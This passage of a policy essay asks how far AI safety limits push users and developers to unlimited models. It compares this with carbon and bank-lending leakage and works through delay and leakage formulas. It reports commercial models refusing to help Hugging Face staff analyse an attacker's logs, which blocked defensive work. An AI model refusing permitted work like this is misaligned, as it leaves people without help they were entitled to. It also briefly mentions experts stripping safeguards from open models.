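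American law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause because it might let authoritarian governments build powerful AI first, and instead wants a slower pace at home, talks with China, and continued controls on chip exports.

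In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal from US companies.

The size of that effect depends partly on what the limit covers. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, points out that a developer under a capability cap could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If China stole those methods, the slowdown might end suddenly. A cap on research compute would leave less to steal, because it would slow the discovery of new methods as well as the development of models.

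The British government plans to seek a compact through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. The G20's members include the United States, China and the EU, so a compact could cover nearly all frontier AI development. But the G20 cannot pass laws or punish a member that breaks a promise, so each government would still have to write the limit into its own law and let others check its enforcement.

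## What the carbon and banking evidence can say about AI

A G20 climate agreement that left out one large polluter would still reduce carbon emissions, but an AI agreement that left out one capable developer might achieve much less, depending on how the harms from different systems combine.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining separate efforts into something everyone shares. Under the summation rule, everyone gets the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each household maintains one stretch of a flood wall. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides.

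In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to countries. Cutting greenhouse gases is a sum problem, because only total emissions matter. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails can reinfect the rest. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem.

The harm from carbon depends on total emissions, so a limit on some emitters still reduces harm whenever the leakage rate is below 100%. Fraud and spam work the same way, since each fraud prevented spares a victim even if others go ahead.

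For other AI harms, such as help with making a dangerous virus, one capable model without limits can be enough. Suppose three capable models have safeguards rated 90, 90 and 30 out of 100. An attacker will pick the model rated 30, so raising one of the others to 100 protects nobody. A low average leakage rate is therefore not very reassuring, because the few people who switch models may be the ones trying to cause harm. Barrett expects countries facing bioterrorism to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines, partly because they can't rely on one another to stop an attack.

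Catastrophic risk doesn't always follow the weakest-link rule, however. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident this year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%, and making one developer perfectly safe lowers it to 8.6%. The risks of rare accidents therefore add up almost like tonnes of carbon. If each developer's chance were 50%, making one perfectly safe would lower the total only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The weakest-link rule fits best when attackers can choose among models, or when every unlimited system is very likely to fail.

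Hirshleifer showed that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can leave the work to others, because their own failure would ruin the result. But the rule helps only if the weakest member wants the result and can afford it. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate smallpox, and about $98 million of outside aid helped finish the eradication, which saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Money may do less to persuade an AI developer that publishes its weights in the belief that the danger is exaggerated.

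### Carbon, banks and AI side by side

The table below separates using AI from training it, because training is much harder to move. It cites two sources not mentioned earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models on price and performance, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a formal model of a race between two developers.

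| | Carbon | Bank loans | Using AI | Training AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | High for a new factory, low between plants that a company already owns | Low, because the borrower stays put | Often below zero: on hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 | High for a whole company, according to Redwood Research, but lower for rented computing |
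| Possible substitutes | Many, though one simulation cut competitiveness leakage from 28% to 3% by adding China to the limit | In Britain, 173 foreign branches beside 104 regulated banks | Many: Mozilla shows open models in places five to eight of a September ranking | Few: Ball and Ramakrishnan had five to ten American firms in mind, and China has several more |
| Can it be copied? | No, each tonne of steel needs its own fuel | No, each loan needs its own money | Yes, and AISI warns that developers cannot withdraw the copies | Partly, through distillation and published research |
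| Speed | Within about three years in California and China's pilots | Within a year in Britain | Within a day: searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of Italy's ban | No frontier developer has moved; open models follow within about three to eight months |
| Measurement | Hundreds of leakage rates, mostly from simulations | Few leakage rates, but detailed loan records | No leakage rate | No leakage rate, though Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter computing |
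| Does risk return? | Yes, through the shared climate | Partly, through loans, guarantees and falling prices | Yes, as the attack on Hugging Face showed | Yes: in *Strategic Preemption*, ruin hits both developers |

Using AI is more like bank lending than carbon, because switching is quick and cheap. Training a model is more like running a cement works, which is harder to move. The British lending estimate of 33% is therefore a more natural starting point for a chatbot rule than the near-zero results for trade in goods. It is only a starting point, because neither field has anything like a downloadable model. When a loan moves, one lender replaces another. But a skilled attacker whom a chatbot turns away could build a hacking tool on an open model and sell it to 50 others, and the limit would then have replaced one attacker with 51.

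The growth of open models is also a poor measure of how many people safeguards have driven away, because many customers would switch for the lower price alone. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. Not everyone can run the largest open models themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so a small criminal group would probably have to use a hosting company, which could watch for misuse.

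The race model shows why returning risk does not make developers careful enough. Suppose deployment costs 10, has a 10% chance of ending in ruin, and ruin costs each of the two developers 100. The leader gains by deploying if the prize for success is worth more than

(10 + 0.1 × 100) ÷ 0.9 = 22

Adding the follower's loss raises the figure to 33. A leader offered a prize of 30 would deploy, even though this would leave the two developers worse off in total. The follower bears its loss however strict its own limits are, whereas a bank can at least lend less to a fund it distrusts.

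### What a delay is worth

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted five months late does almost the same damage, but delay can matter more with AI. Suppose a developer withholds a hacking model, and an unlimited developer will match it m months later whatever anyone does. The limit prevents nothing permanently, but it gives people m more months before such a model is available.

Assume that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in existing software, and that defenders with early access fix k of them a month. When attackers get an equal model, they find

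1,000 − k × m

flaws still open. With m = 5 and k = 100, half the flaws are gone. With k = 10, 950 remain. If defenders fix nothing, or if attackers already have an equal model, the wait has protected no software.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a real test of k. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from late May, estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but people had to check each finding before reporting it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

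By September the total had reached 26,153 findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of the total, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The percentage is low partly because the total includes minor flaws, false alarms and findings that nobody had yet checked. Of the 2,736 findings that had reached the ledger, 7% were fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier also distrusts the data, because Anthropic withholds the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

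Organisations that control their own code moved faster. Firefox's developers fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. The same five months can therefore help a browser a lot but a library with two volunteer maintainers very little. Repair is also a best-shot good, since one good patch serves every user who installs it, and Hirshleifer's theory predicts the most free-riding on such goods.

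Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, derives the chance that a head start works. Defenders must have their protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

Here τ is the head start in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders need, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need. The last row of the table is Commey's own example. The other two rows use a five-month head start, about the time between the releases of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

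| Defenders need | Attackers need | Head start | Chance that defenders are in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 months | 5 months | 92% |
| 6 months | 5 months | 5 months | 38% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |

In the last case, even an endless head start would raise the chance only to one in nine. If defenders are slow, even a long delay can make almost no difference.

How long attackers must wait for a comparable model also depends on who they are. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that AISI had found GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. An attacker who could hide from OpenAI's monitoring therefore waited about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, while one who needed an open model waited about seven months. The wait for an open model is shorter when measured by general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight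 Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. Commey warns that well-funded attackers may find a substitute sooner than small defenders do, in which case withholding a model delays the defenders more than the attackers.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) compares this work with adapting to climate change, which receives 27% of climate finance, according to the OECD. It predicts that limits on capability will become less feasible and less effective over time, which makes it more important to use the months of delay they provide. If no defence is possible, a delay still gives everyone m more months without the harm, but it doesn't change what happens afterwards.

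### Two limits in the leakage formula

In this example, where all the numbers are assumptions, a consumer chatbot refuses to write 100 scam messages. Of these, 80 are for casual scammers and would each do 1 unit of harm, and 20 are for professionals and would each do 3, so the refusals prevent 140 units of harm on the chatbot. Casual scammers take 10% of their refused requests to an unlimited model and professionals take 90%, so 8 casual and 18 professional messages get written there, with 62 units of harm.

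d = 26 ÷ 100 = 0.26

r = (62 ÷ 26) ÷ (140 ÷ 100) = 1.7

L = 0.26 × 1.7 = 44%

The rule prevents 78 units of harm in total, 72 of them from the casual scammers, and barely affects the professionals. Commey makes the same point about safeguards on open models, which experts can remove but which may still stop people who wouldn't bother to. If the unlimited model made every displaced message twice as harmful, leakage would rise to 89%, but the rule would still do some good because each fraud prevented reduces the total harm. Even 44% leakage would be alarming if the professionals wanted to make a virus, because a single success could do enormous harm.

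Displaced requests can also be useful. After the July attack on Hugging Face, its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack code, so the staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The safeguard had displaced defensive work, so a regulator that counted every displaced request as a harm would get the sign of r wrong.

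In another example with assumed numbers, a cap on the largest American training runs removes 100 units of training. Money and staff then move abroad, adding 10 units at developers with no limits, where each unit is three times as risky.

L = 0.1 × 3 = 30%

If foreign developers also had less to copy, and so made 20 units less progress, d would be −0.1 and leakage −30%. But American companies might put 50 units into methods that the cap doesn't cover. If those methods were as risky as the training they replaced, they would add 50 percentage points to leakage, making it 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. The answer for the chatbot depends mostly on which users leave. For the training cap, it depends on how much followers learn from leaders and how much of the work the cap covers.

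### Objections to the comparison

Christoph, who proposed a carbon-style market for computing power, concedes that "compute is not harm". The units in the training example obscure this difference. Suppose a follower uses only 5 extra units of computing but, by copying, recovers 80% of the capability that the cap prevented. Leakage is then 5% measured in computing and 80% measured in capability. Neither figure measures leakage of harm, which also depends on what people do with the model.

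Scoring risk directly would bring back the problem of gamed risk weights. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes such scores for AI, describes gaming as the most structurally important way its scheme could fail.

Carbon prices and capital requirements also only make an activity more expensive. A user whose request a chatbot refuses cannot pay extra for the answer, and so has a stronger reason to go elsewhere. But chatbots refuse only a few requests, so most customers have no reason to leave.

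Motives differ too. Factory owners and lenders move for profit, while a government might speed up its AI programme to gain a military advantage over a rival that has slowed down. Neither the carbon studies nor the bank studies measured this kind of response, which could make leakage from a national AI limit much higher than they suggest.

These objections are reasons not to apply a figure from carbon or banking to AI, but they don't justify assuming the worst. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes displacement as a predictable result of regulating AI by risk category and warns that harm may reappear elsewhere with greater intensity, but it includes no measurements. Carbon economists once had equally plausible reasons to expect factories to relocate, and when they measured the effect, they found a clear shift in investment but not in trade.

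AI companies could also make a rough estimate of d for closed models. Anthropic says that other developers have seen some of the same distillers on their platforms, so two companies could count how many users banned by one appear at the other within a month. This count would miss anyone who downloaded an open model instead, and those may be the people a safeguard most needs to stop.
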